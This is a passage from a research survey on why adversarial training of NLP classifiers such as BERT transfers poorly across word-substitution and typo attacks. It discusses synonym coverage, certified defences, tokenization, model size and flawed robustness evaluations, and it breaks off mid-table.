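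It is harder to tell how much of the loss came from missing synonyms, because the GloVe list was probably worse as well as different. Ordinary vectors like GloVe's often place opposites close together, so training on the list would sometimes teach a model to ignore a real change of meaning. This may have done little harm here, since swapping "rise" for "fall" rarely changes the topic of a news item, and all three defences had slightly higher clean accuracy with the GloVe list. A cleaner experiment would be to split one list at random, train on one half and attack with the other.

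Li and colleagues report the overlap between the lists as a share of the defenders' list. About 70% of the words in that list also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. This explanation depends on the share of the attackers' synonyms that the defenders had trained on, which these figures do not give.

Part of the surviving gain may also come from averaging. SAFER and DNE average over many altered copies, which can blunt an attack whatever synonym list they use. Li and colleagues averaged the copies' scores here because a majority vote hides the small changes in score that guide an attack. But ASCC, which does no averaging, still kept 46% of its gain under TextFooler and 65% under TextBugger, so some real protection seems to extend beyond the list.

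Li and colleagues recommend that future tests assume the defender does not know the attacker's synonyms. Other researchers have followed this advice unevenly. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) trains without a synonym list and calls advance knowledge of the attacker's synonyms "an ideal assumption". *SemRoDe* (2024) tests a defence trained on one set of synonyms against attackers that use others. But *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still defines its goal as keeping the model's answer the same when words are replaced from a fixed list of their nearest neighbours.

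### Wider sets

If training covers too few rewordings, covering more should help. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training DNE with two versions of its region, the wider of which also included synonyms of synonyms. On IMDB, accuracy under PWWS was 81.4% with the wider version and 67.2% with the narrower one. Under an unrestricted genetic attack, it was 75.4% with the wider version and 30.4% with the narrower one. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was nearly the same for both.

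The defence itself causes some of this damage. If an attacker swaps "perfect" for "spotless", DNE then mixes in synonyms of "spotless", some of which are not synonyms of "perfect". A model trained only on the narrower region has never seen those mixtures. Its failure on them still shows that the invariance it learned did not extend even to synonyms of synonyms.

A set of replacement words can also be too large. Ye and colleagues used a convolutional network on IMDB and varied the number of neighbours from which SAFER draws replacements. The last row gives the share of reviews for which they could guarantee the right answer.

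| Neighbours per word (at most) | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Guaranteed accuracy | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

Part of the rise up to 100 neighbours comes from how the guarantee is calculated, since larger neighbourhoods overlap more. The fall in ordinary accuracy beyond that point is easier to interpret, because a word's thousandth neighbour seldom means the same thing as the word itself, and a model that treats the two alike loses information it needs.

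The most extreme option is to merge each word with its synonyms, their synonyms, and so on. Jia and colleagues calculated that this would put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong and colleagues report that a merging defence scored 71.3% on IMDB both with and without an attack, while ASCC scored 79.0% with an attack and 82.5% without one.

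### FreeLB++

Embedding-space training needs no synonym list. Li and colleagues found a simple way to widen the region it covers. FreeLB keeps the total shift of the word vectors within a small limit ε. FreeLB++ removes the limit and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. With steps of length α, t steps can move the vectors at most tα, so the number of steps now sets the size of the region. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack, in percent.

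| Training | AG News: TextFooler / TextBugger / BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler / TextBugger / BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1 / 23.5 / 27.2 | 10.3 / 5.3 / 5.8 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 / 32.9 / 43.9 | 29.4 / 22.9 / 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 / 55.9 / 41.8 | 45.3 / 42.9 / 39.9 |

These are large gains, and accuracy on unaltered text also rose, from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB. With too many steps, both kinds of accuracy began to fall. Li and colleagues suggest that the shifted vectors then no longer resemble the original text.

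BERT-Attack on AG News is the exception, with 41.8% for FreeLB++ and 43.9% for plain FreeLB. A two-point difference on 1,000 texts could easily be chance, so FreeLB++ may not have made BERT more vulnerable. But it clearly did not come close to the 20-point gain it brought against TextFooler.

Two other results make one possible reason unlikely, which is that the wider region takes in more neighbours from a vector space, where TextFooler finds its substitutes, but not more of the words that BERT proposes for a given context. On IMDB, FreeLB++ nearly doubled accuracy under BERT-Attack. On AG News, Li and colleagues widened the region for PGD training in the same way, which raised accuracy under BERT-Attack from 31.5% to 45.3%.

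FreeLB probably had less room to improve. With its small region, it already scored about as well against BERT-Attack on AG News as PGD did with any region, so something other than width may keep both methods near 45%. For example, some of BERT-Attack's substitutes may change the topic of a news item, and no amount of invariance training should protect against that. The exception does show that a region can be wide enough for one attack's substitutes and still leave room for improvement against another's, so a single setting such as ε does not measure how much of language a model has covered.

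These results conflict with those of Altinisik and colleagues, who found that PGD training made TextFooler more successful against BERT on IMDB. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, PGD training with the usual small limit raised accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 10.3% to 26.0%. The benchmark's attacks could change no more than a tenth of the words in a review, which may partly explain the disagreement.

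### One code for many spellings

A defence can make many texts identical before the model reads them, instead of training the model to treat them alike. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) does this for typos. It assumes an attacker who can make one edit in every word but must leave the first and last letters in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has over 431 million such versions.

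The method sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters and replaces every word with the code for its cluster. A typo gets the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it. BERT then uses only these codes as input, both in training and when it makes predictions.

The difficulty is that different words can produce the same typo. "Aut" may come from "at" or from "aunt". Putting both in one cluster makes the code stable, but BERT can no longer tell the words apart. Jones and colleagues call the ability to tell words apart fidelity, and choose the clusters C that maximize a weighted sum of the two goals:

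$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\, \mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\, \mathrm{Stab}(C), \qquad \mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\, |B(w)|$$

ρ(w) is the frequency of the word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. Fid(C) falls when several frequent words share a cluster. The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster and keeps merging the pair that improves Φ most, until no merger helps.

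Most sentences can now produce only a few sequences of codes, so Jones and colleagues could test every sequence for nearly every sentence. Averaged over six GLUE tasks, BERT with these codes gave the right answer for every permitted typo on 71.3% of texts. BERT with a spelling corrector, the best earlier defence they tested, scored 35.3% under an attack that tried only a tiny fraction of the typos. Training on four copies of each text with random typos gave only 12.2%. The codes lowered accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%.

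The contrast between 71.3% and 12.2% strongly supports the coverage explanation for typos. The same BERT architecture that learned little from examples did well once the codes covered the whole set of typos. But the protection is still limited to the typos the codes were built to cover. Jones and colleagues built a new set of codes for an attack that could scramble all the inner letters of a word, and BERT scored 81.4% with them.

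### Predictions that fail

Narrow coverage does not fully explain the weak transfer. If it did, a model trained on a large set of rewordings should resist any attack that uses only rewordings from that set. In the TextAttack grid, however, training on DeepWordBug did not raise accuracy under the Pruthi attack, although DeepWordBug can produce almost all of the same typos. Still, no training could have helped where a typo destroyed the only clue to the answer.

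The explanation also underestimates transfer if training protects only against rewordings inside the trained set. AG News items average 44 words, so Li and colleagues' attacks could change 13 of them. Under the earlier assumption of 70% coverage, only 1% of rewordings that change 13 words would lie wholly inside the set, yet the three defences kept between 37% and 46% of their gain under TextFooler. Protection evidently extends to some rewordings outside the set, but the explanation does not specify how far. It is therefore consistent with almost any amount of transfer unless someone measures how far the new rewordings are from the set.

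A more varied training set does not reliably help either. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, training text-scoring models on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains, and could make rerankers (which sort search results) more vulnerable to small edits and word swaps. Stronger training on word swaps consistently improved robustness to word swaps, even those proposed by a masked language model. Altinisik and colleagues found the opposite for BERT on IMDB, where back-translation gave better protection than training on any of the attacks.

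The most serious difficulty is that many texts still fool a model that has the attackers' own synonym list. Even with that list, SAFER's accuracy on AG News dropped from 93.8% on unaltered text to 46.6% under TextFooler. FreeLB++, which uses no list, did better at 51.5%. A model can share the attackers' list without covering every combination of its words. Interval training does cover every combination, and it lost only about six points under attack on IMDB. But Jia and colleagues achieved that with a small convolutional network and at most eight substitutes per word. The limits that interval training computes grow looser with every layer, and for a network as deep as BERT they are too loose to guarantee anything.

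## Third explanation: limits of the architecture and pretraining

If a model has trained on the attackers' own synonyms and still fails, it may lack something that no choice of training texts can supply. Suppose fine-tuning teaches BERT that "spotless" is praise, just as "perfect" is. This helps with "immaculate" only if the model already represents "immaculate" as close to "spotless" and far from "dreadful". A fine-tuning set is too small to teach these relations for a whole vocabulary, so most of them have to come from pretraining. But BERT is pretrained to predict hidden words from their context, and "perfect" and "dreadful" often fit the same context equally well. If pretraining leaves the model with a poor sense of which words mean the same, it has to learn each new rewording separately, and a larger S(x) only adds more rewordings to learn one at a time.

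Two earlier results fit this account. On AdvGLUE, three models without robust training (T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa) beat every BERT and RoBERTa model that had it. Training on misspellings barely helped even the version of ESIM that reads letters, so Liu and colleagues concluded that its weakness did not come only from how it represented words.

"Architecture and pretraining" includes four possible limits: the form in which text enters the model, the type of network, the network's size, and what it learned in pretraining. Each needs a different remedy. For example, making the model larger may not stop it from splitting misspelled words badly.

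### Robust word vectors

Dong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the input. In their ASCC training, the mixture of synonym vectors that replaces the vector of a word x_i is

$$\hat{v}(x_i) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here s_ij is the j-th permitted substitute for the word (the word itself counts as a substitute), v(s_ij) is its vector, and w_ij is its weight in the mixture. Since the mixture consists of real word vectors, each training step adjusts the vectors of all the substitutes in proportion to their weights. Older embedding-space training adds a separate shift to the original word's vector, so a training step doesn't change the substitutes' vectors.

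Dong and colleagues then froze the finished vectors and trained new models on clean text in the ordinary way. The table compares these models with models that used frozen GloVe vectors. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean text and under a genetic attack.

| Model and dataset | GloVe vectors | ASCC vectors |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 88.5 / 7.9 | 84.1 / 73.4 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 86.4 / 8.6 | 84.2 / 72.0 |
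| Bag of words, SNLI | 80.1 / 35.8 | 77.9 / 69.6 |
| Decomposable attention, SNLI | 82.6 / 41.8 | 77.8 / 72.1 |

The LSTM was trained without attacked text, yet its accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 73.4%. Full ASCC training of an LSTM reached 79.0%, so the vectors alone provide most of the benefit. They also work in a different type of network. A convolutional network with vectors from an LSTM scored 71.9% under attack, almost the same as with vectors from another convolutional network, although its clean accuracy was lower (78.5% against 84.2%).

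So the LSTM could give stable answers, but ordinary word vectors had prevented it from doing so. However, the attack used the same list of substitutes used to train the ASCC vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that the vectors bring together synonyms from outside the list. When Li and colleagues had the attacks use a different list, a BERT trained with ASCC lost about half of its gain under TextFooler.

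### Subword pieces and typos

BERT has a further problem with typos. It does not have a vector for every word, so it splits unfamiliar words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, each time taking the longest piece that matches the next letters. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", which BERT splits into "nat", "ue" and "e". On its own, "nat" means a supporter of national independence, so one wrong letter replaces the vector for "nature" with three unrelated ones.

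Some typos do less damage. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), "robustness" consists of the pieces "robust" and "ness", and the typo "robustnesss" keeps both and only adds an "s". The damage also depends on which word contains the typo. One typo in the most informative word of each text lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in the least informative word lowered it only to 91.7%.

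Splitting could easily hinder transfer, because two typos in the same word may produce entirely different pieces. Learning what "nat", "ue" and "e" stand for does not teach a model what the pieces of the next misspelling stand for. Newer models still split words this way. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single piece, while the typo "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg".

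Fine-tuning can't easily repair this, since the pretrained vectors belong to the old pieces. *Noisy Text Data* describes feeding BERT whole misspelled words or short runs of letters instead, but most of these aren't in its vocabulary. The robust encodings of Jones and colleagues avoid the problem by giving a word and its typos the same code before they reach BERT. Their success is good evidence that typos were a problem mainly because of the input.

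Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) test the effect of splitting more directly in *TokSuite*. They pretrained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. All the models had the same architecture, the same mix of training data and about a billion parameters. They then asked the models simple questions, such as the capital of France, in five languages, and repeated the questions with typos, keyboard errors, odd formatting and other everyday changes. They did not use an attack to search for the models' mistakes, and none of the models had robust training.

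Splitting text into finer pieces evidently solves only part of the problem, because even a model that reads single bytes loses accuracy on noisy text. On English spelling and grammar errors, the model with the byte-level tokenizer ByT5 lost 4% of its original score, against an average of 11%. But on English "noise", which includes random typos and look-alike letters, it lost 14%, against an average of 15%. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for their letter-reading ESIM.

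Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size, but their figures support this only weakly. Averaged over all the changes, 13 of the 14 models lost between 22% and 27% of their accuracy. Increasing the size of a model with one of these tokenizers from 300 million to 7 billion parameters reduced its loss from 26% to 22%, a difference nearly as large as the spread among the 13 models. The remaining model, which used a tokenizer called TokenMonster, lost only 17%, but it also did worse on the unaltered questions.

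### Certified methods and the type of network

Defences that prove no permitted substitution can change a model's answer depend heavily on the type of network. One of them, interval bound propagation, needs a separate rule for every operation. It encloses the possible values in boxes, and the empty space in these boxes grows with the depth of the network and the number of coordinates in each vector, as Dong and colleagues point out. Even in a two-dimensional projection of GloVe vectors, the smallest convex region around a word's substitutes filled only 29% of the box on average. A shallow convolutional network has few steps at which the bounds can loosen, whereas an LSTM repeats its operations for every word and so becomes very deep on a long review.

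*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* takes a different approach and limits how fast the network's output can change. It defines a Growth Bound Matrix M, whose entry M_ij is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j, anywhere in the permitted range. If a substitution shifts the input by δ, then

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

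If M_ij is 0.5 and the substitution moves only coordinate j, by 0.2, the output can change by at most 0.1. Training minimizes the ordinary loss and the sum of the entries of M together, with a weight β balancing the two. The method needs no synonym list, because M limits the effect of a shift in any direction.

M requires a separate derivation for each type of network, and the paper provides three. For a convolutional network, each entry of M is the largest weight through which an input coordinate can affect the output. For S4, a state space model that linearly updates a running summary of the text, M can be computed using only products of the weight matrices. An LSTM is harder because its gates multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the method has to bound each quantity separately. The paper has no derivation for Transformers such as BERT.

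The table gives its results on IMDB for a convolutional network and a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions. Each cell lists percentage accuracy on unaltered text, under PWWS, and under PSO.

| Training | Convolutional network | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 / 0.6 / 1.4 | 89.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7 / 75.9 / 75.9 | 77.6 / 67.5 / 67.6 |
| ASCC | 84.8 / 74.0 / 74.5 | 84.3 / 74.2 / 75.5 |
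| Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2 / 76.3 / 84.3 | 89.6 / 76.8 / 84.3 |

These are strong results, particularly as clean accuracy rose slightly, and training the BiLSTM took less than a tenth as long as training with interval bounds. S4 gained much less from the same method, scoring 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO.

The paper mistakenly calls the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy". It is accuracy under the PSO attack, and a better search might find damaging texts that PSO missed. For the BiLSTM, the calculation of M also covers only the last step in each direction, so it doesn't follow the effect of an early substitution through the rest of the review.

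The paper also reports 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for BERT on 500 IMDB reviews, compared with 10.3% for an ordinary BERT. In this experiment, a frozen BERT supplies word vectors to a BiLSTM or a convolutional network, and M describes only the network on top. Replacing one word can change the vectors that BERT produces for all the others. The method does not limit that change, so it gives no guarantee for BERT, though the score may well be accurate.

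A follow-up, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), also limits how quickly the slopes themselves change. It covers even fewer networks, only the LSTM and the convolutional network, and the new term has no effect on the convolutional network unless its activation function is smooth. The paper reports large gains, such as 90.7% under PSO on Yahoo! Answers, a topic classification dataset, compared with 67.3% for the Growth Bound Matrix alone. But Bouri and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the 90.7% is about 57% of all texts. They copied the 67.3% from the earlier paper, which describes its test texts only as a random sample. If that sample included texts the model had already misclassified, the new method did worse than the old one.

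The lack of a certificate for BERT is a limit of the proofs and doesn't necessarily mean that BERT is less robust. Applying the same training to several types of network is a fairer way to compare them. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, an LSTM trained with ASCC scored 79.0% under the genetic attack, and a convolutional network scored 78.2%. With interval bounds, the scores were 64.7% and 75.0%. The LSTM was well behind with interval bounds but not with ASCC, so the type of network can't have been the main limit there.

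### Pretraining

The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate because pretrained models usually differ in several ways at once. BERT and RoBERTa are the best pair to compare because they have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in pretraining. RoBERTa's higher AdvGLUE score (50.2% against 33.7%) suggests that better pretraining helps, although AdvGLUE tests models on stored texts.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, good pretraining did not ensure a robust model after fine-tuning. They applied ASCC to BERT as well as to an LSTM, which had far less pretraining. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, BERT scored 70.2%, almost 9 points below the LSTM. BERT's clean accuracy after ASCC was also lower, at 77.5% against the LSTM's 82.5%, so the method may have suited BERT badly.

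### Model size

Model size is easier to vary on its own. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), into classifiers. They tested the Pythia models on six tasks: detecting spam, classifying IMDB reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. They tested the Qwen2.5 models on the first four.

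The attacks append tokens to a text rather than reword it, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewording. However, few other studies have measured how robustness training transfers over such a range of model sizes.

Size alone did not reliably make the classifiers robust. On IMDB, an attack called GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones did somewhat better on IMDB and at choosing the more harmless conversation, but not on spam. Size generally mattered less for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset and narrower range of model sizes are part of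 the reason.

They then adversarially trained Pythia classifiers of every size and Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, while accuracy on clean data usually held steady or improved.

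Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked text, though they needed more computation overall. Part of this advantage was that they started out more robust. Within each family, models of all sizes improved at similar rates.

Howe and colleagues also ran several cross-attack tests.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
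| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Robustness transferred well at every size |
| RandomToken, a weak baseline | GCG | Success against small Pythia models fell from over 95% to under 75%; larger models benefited less |
| GCG, tokens at the end | GCG, tokens 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG, tokens at the end | GCG, tokens at the start | No model transferred reliably |

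Larger models had no advantage in the move from GCG to BEAST, which put their tokens in the same place. They did have an advantage when the tokens were moved a short way into the text, although even the smallest Qwen2.5 model handled this change on spam but failed on the harder task of choosing between conversations. With RandomToken, small models gained more, and Howe and colleagues suspect this is because they had not yet learned a simple rule about strange endings.

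The last row resembles the result for Jia and Liang's question-answering models, which learned to resist a distractor at the end of a paragraph but not at the beginning. Even a model with billions of parameters apparently learned a defence tied partly to position, though Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model. Larger models can evidently extend a defence further than small ones, but the defence is still narrow if it works only near the end of a text.

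Evidence on how model size affects robustness to rewording itself is more limited. Howe and colleagues cite Zeyu Yang and others, who found in 2024 that larger models were somewhat more robust to a word-substitution attack. Altıntaş and colleagues found that going from 300 million to 7 billion parameters helped mostly with noise such as typos and made little difference to the other changes they tested.

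### The same BERT with better training

The main objection to this explanation is that other training methods made BERT far more robust, starting from the same architecture and pretrained weights. ASCC raised its accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, and FreeLB++ raised it under TextFooler from 10.3% to 45.3%. The BERT models in earlier transfer tests had therefore not reached the limit of what the network could do. The frozen BERT with a Growth Bound Matrix on top also supports this objection. If its 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler holds up against stronger searches, BERT's pretrained vectors already contained most of what a stable film-review classifier needs.

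A defender of the third explanation can reply that gains against known attack families do not show that a model can generally recognize when two texts mean the same thing. This reply works well against the ASCC result of 70.2%. The genetic attack used ASCC's own synonym list, and BERT's clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, so the model had also lost distinctions it needed. The Growth Bound Matrix paper lists an ASCC-trained BERT with only 19.4% under TextFooler on the same dataset. That model kept a clean accuracy of 87.8%, so its training must have differed, and the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 70.2% as a measure of robustness to synonyms in general.

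FreeLB++ is harder to dismiss because it uses no synonym list and improved robustness to three attacks on IMDB. But all three attacks make small changes to individual words, and none rearranges a sentence.

This reply can explain away any success, because no finite number of attacks can establish that a model handles every rewording. The explanation would be testable if it predicted, for example, that robustness to an unseen kind of rewording soon stops improving with further fine-tuning but rises when the same fine-tuning starts from a better pretrained model. Howe and colleagues found a similar effect of model size in their test with tokens inside the text, where the same training carried over further in larger models. The equivalent experiment for rewording would train several pretrained models on the same attacked texts, then run fresh attacks of a kind none of them had seen.

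## How flawed tests distort the picture

All three explanations depend on published scores measuring robustness, which they do only partly. If an attack changes a text's meaning, a model that correctly changes its prediction is marked wrong, so it looks less robust than it is. A model looks more robust than it is when the attack misses altered texts that would cause errors. Both problems can occur in one experiment, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

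### Rewordings that change the meaning

Ivgi and Berant report that TextFooler in one case replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing". In a film review this turns praise into criticism, but the usual scoring still counts it as a successful attack if the model changes its answer. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. BERT-Attack replaced "love" with "hate" in a review that begins "I love the way that it took chances", but the label stayed positive.

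Chen and colleagues also hired annotators to judge the output of three attacks. The annotators rated only 25.5% of the texts as valid for an attack that takes its words from a language model, 20.0% for one that uses synonyms and 31.5% for one that makes typos. The share of invalid texts probably overstates the share of wrong labels, because a text can lose some of its original meaning and still be clearly positive or negative. Asthana and colleagues asked only about the label, and about half of their attacked sentiment texts had kept it. In AdvGLUE, annotators rejected 63% of the word-level texts that reached them.

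Bad texts are common partly because an attack searches for any rewording that changes the model's answer, and changing the meaning is a good way to do that. The scoring adds to the problem because a single wrong answer among all the rewordings counts as a failure. If 1% of an attack's candidates reverse the meaning and the attack tries 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one reverses it, in which case even a perfect reader would be marked as failing.

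Chen and colleagues show how much this worst-case scoring matters. In one test, they used fixed rules to generate at least 100 altered versions of each text. When the changes were small, RoBERTa classified 84.5% of the versions correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 13.5% of the original texts. They recommend reporting both the average and worst-case scores, and giving more weight to lightly altered texts, which are more likely to be valid.

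Automatic filters solve only part of the problem. A threshold on sentence similarity or fluency may accept a swap that reverses the meaning, such as "unconvincing" for "convincing", but reject a typo that readers can still understand, such as "chancs" for "chances".

### How robust is BERT to valid synonyms?

A second 2020 paper led by John Morris, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tightened the constraints on attacks such as TextFooler to preserve more of the meaning and grammar, and success rates fell steeply. Hauser and colleagues (2021) go further in *BERT is Robust!*, arguing that BERT largely withstands valid synonym swaps and that most successful attacks work by giving it bad text.

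The drop in success rates doesn't by itself prove that invalid rewordings inflated the original figures. Tighter constraints also remove valid rewordings, and any attack does worse with fewer options. A better test is to check which rewordings are valid and see whether the model still fails on those. Ivgi and Berant came close to doing this. People still classified nearly all of their attacked IMDB reviews correctly, but an ordinary model's accuracy under attack was only 41.2%.

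Accuracy under attack was 80.5% on SST-2, with the same synonym dictionary and limit of swapping about a tenth of the words. That limit allows only one or two swaps in a short sentence but about 20 in a typical IMDB review. Hauser and colleagues thus seem roughly right about a few good synonyms in a short text, but in long texts many small valid changes can still together cause a wrong answer.

### Training on wrong labels

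Invalid rewordings do further damage when they enter the training data with their old labels. A model trained on "unconvincing" with the label "positive" learns to ignore a word that should affect its prediction. Yoo and Qi suspect that something like this happened with A2T-MLM, their language-model variant of A2T. Their results fit this explanation, since training on the variant lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SNLI and made it more vulnerable to TextFooler on Yelp. However, Altinisik and colleagues found that the same kind of training protected well against TextFooler on IMDB.

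Wrong labels can also make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose an attack can reverse the true meaning of 40% of the reviews in a test set. A model that classifies every review by its true meaning then scores at most 60% under this attack, whatever other attack it was trained on. But a model trained on this attack's own output can exceed 60% by learning to give reversed reviews their original labels, which are now wrong. The gap between the two models would look like a failure of transfer.

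Yoo and Qi's weakest result was on SNLI, where A2T training gave only 3% of the protection against the variant that direct training gave. That seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. But if many of the variant's swaps changed whether one sentence follows from the other, a model could achieve some of that improvement only by training on wrong labels. Human labels for a sample of the variant's SNLI texts would show how large this effect is.

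### Attacks that cannot find their way

Tests can also err in the other direction because most rewording attacks depend on the model's confidence. TextFooler uses this confidence to choose which words to attack and which replacements to keep. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that a model can make such an attack fail without becoming any more robust.

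A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, l_c for each label c. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a higher one makes them more equal. Neither changes which label is most probable, so the model's answers stay the same.

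Suppose a review's logit for "positive" is 4 points above its logit for "negative". At temperature T = 1, the probability of "positive" is 98.2%. Replacing one word reduces the lead to 1.5 points and the probability to 81.8%. The attack keeps this replacement because it brings the model closer to a mistake. Replacing a second word puts "negative" 1 point ahead, and the label changes.

At T = 0.01, leads of 4 and 1.5 points both give a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1. The first replacement now appears to have no effect, so the attack has no reason to keep it and may never reach the pair that works. Ranking the words also fails, because deleting an important word and deleting a trivial one both seem to change nothing. The model still gets the damaging text wrong, even if the attack doesn't find it.

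Raina and colleagues compared the word rankings that TextFooler produced for an ordinary model and for an overconfident copy that gave identical answers. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order.

Exposing the problem is simple. The tester takes a set of labelled validation texts and finds the temperature at which the model's probabilities fit the correct labels best:

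$$T_a = \arg\min_{T} \sum_i -\log P(c_i^{*} \mid x_i; T)$$

where c_i* is the correct label of text x_i. The tester then attacks a copy of the model with its logits divided by T_a, and tries the resulting texts on the original model. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two always choose the same label. For models with too little confidence, this often isn't enough, and Raina and colleagues instead search for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage.

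The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film-review sentences also known as MR. Each cell gives the percentage under TextFooler and under DeepWordBug.

| Model | Normal test | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 / 20.1 | 17.8 / 20.1 |
| Same model, made overconfident | 54.4 / 65.6 | 17.8 / 21.6 |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalization | 47.2 / 59.1 | 18.8 / 21.1 |
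| PGD, with gradient normalization | 58.0 / 67.0 | 17.7 / 25.7 |
| ASCC, with gradient normalization | 54.3 / 67.4 | 15.1 / 26.8 |

In the second row, a change that left every answer the same tripled the measured robustness. The next three rows are more worrying because nobody set out to make those models overconfident. Gradient normalization gives every weight update the same overall size during training. Updates normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, so keeping them large presumably pushes the logits further apart. Raina and colleagues discovered the effect while adapting a training method from image recognition. The method seemed to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but accuracy was only 18.4% after rescaling.

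Raina and colleagues tested the overconfident model from that experiment on texts that TextFooler had found against the ordinary model, and it still classified 52.5% of them correctly. A fixed test that reuses stored texts, like the one that gave A2T its best scores, can therefore miss the same weakness that a badly guided new attack misses.

Some adversarial training avoids this problem. PGD, FreeLB, ASCC and training on DeepWordBug's typos all kept their scores after rescaling when run without gradient normalization. Their gains were real but much smaller than those in the table.

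### Counting votes

Defences such as SAFER classify many altered copies of a text, then either average the copies' logits or take a vote among their predicted labels. Li and colleagues tested both versions of SAFER on AG News. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting.

Voting hides the same information as extreme confidence does. If a replacement weakens the right answer in every copy but changes none of their votes, the result is still unanimous, and TextFooler drops the replacement as useless. The effect should be strongest when the copies are nearly alike and so tend to agree. The results for RanMASK, a similar defence that hides random words, fit this. Voting raised accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6% with 5% of the words hidden, but only from 37.9% to 47.9% with 90% hidden.

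Unlike changing the temperature, voting can change the model's answers, so some of SAFER's 47-point gain may be real. A real attacker who sees only the votes would also find the model harder to attack. But an attacker with a copy of the model could average the logits to find damaging texts and then try them on the voting version. Li and colleagues don't report this test, but they recommend averaging logits in any comparison of defences because researchers had no effective way to attack a vote.

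### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also used temperature as a defence. If training divides the logits by a large T, they must be further apart to achieve the same loss, so an attack has to change them more to reverse the answer. At test time the model uses the undivided logits, which makes it extremely confident, so this defence in particular needs rescaling before evaluators can judge it.

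When DeBERTa was trained at a temperature of T = 200, its accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes appeared to be 56.6%. Rescaling reduced this to 26.8%, still 8 points better than the same training at T = 1. Both models used gradient normalization, which adds to the overconfidence. But on the full AG News training set, raising the temperature to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

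This makes it hard to interpret one of the most striking recent results. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared defences on six datasets, including high-temperature training and a variant of their own that adjusts the temperature for each text:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha H(p)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when the model is least certain. They set T_base to 10 and α to 0.5. The table gives accuracy under attack for BERT on SST-2, in percent.

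| Training | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.6 | 28.1 |
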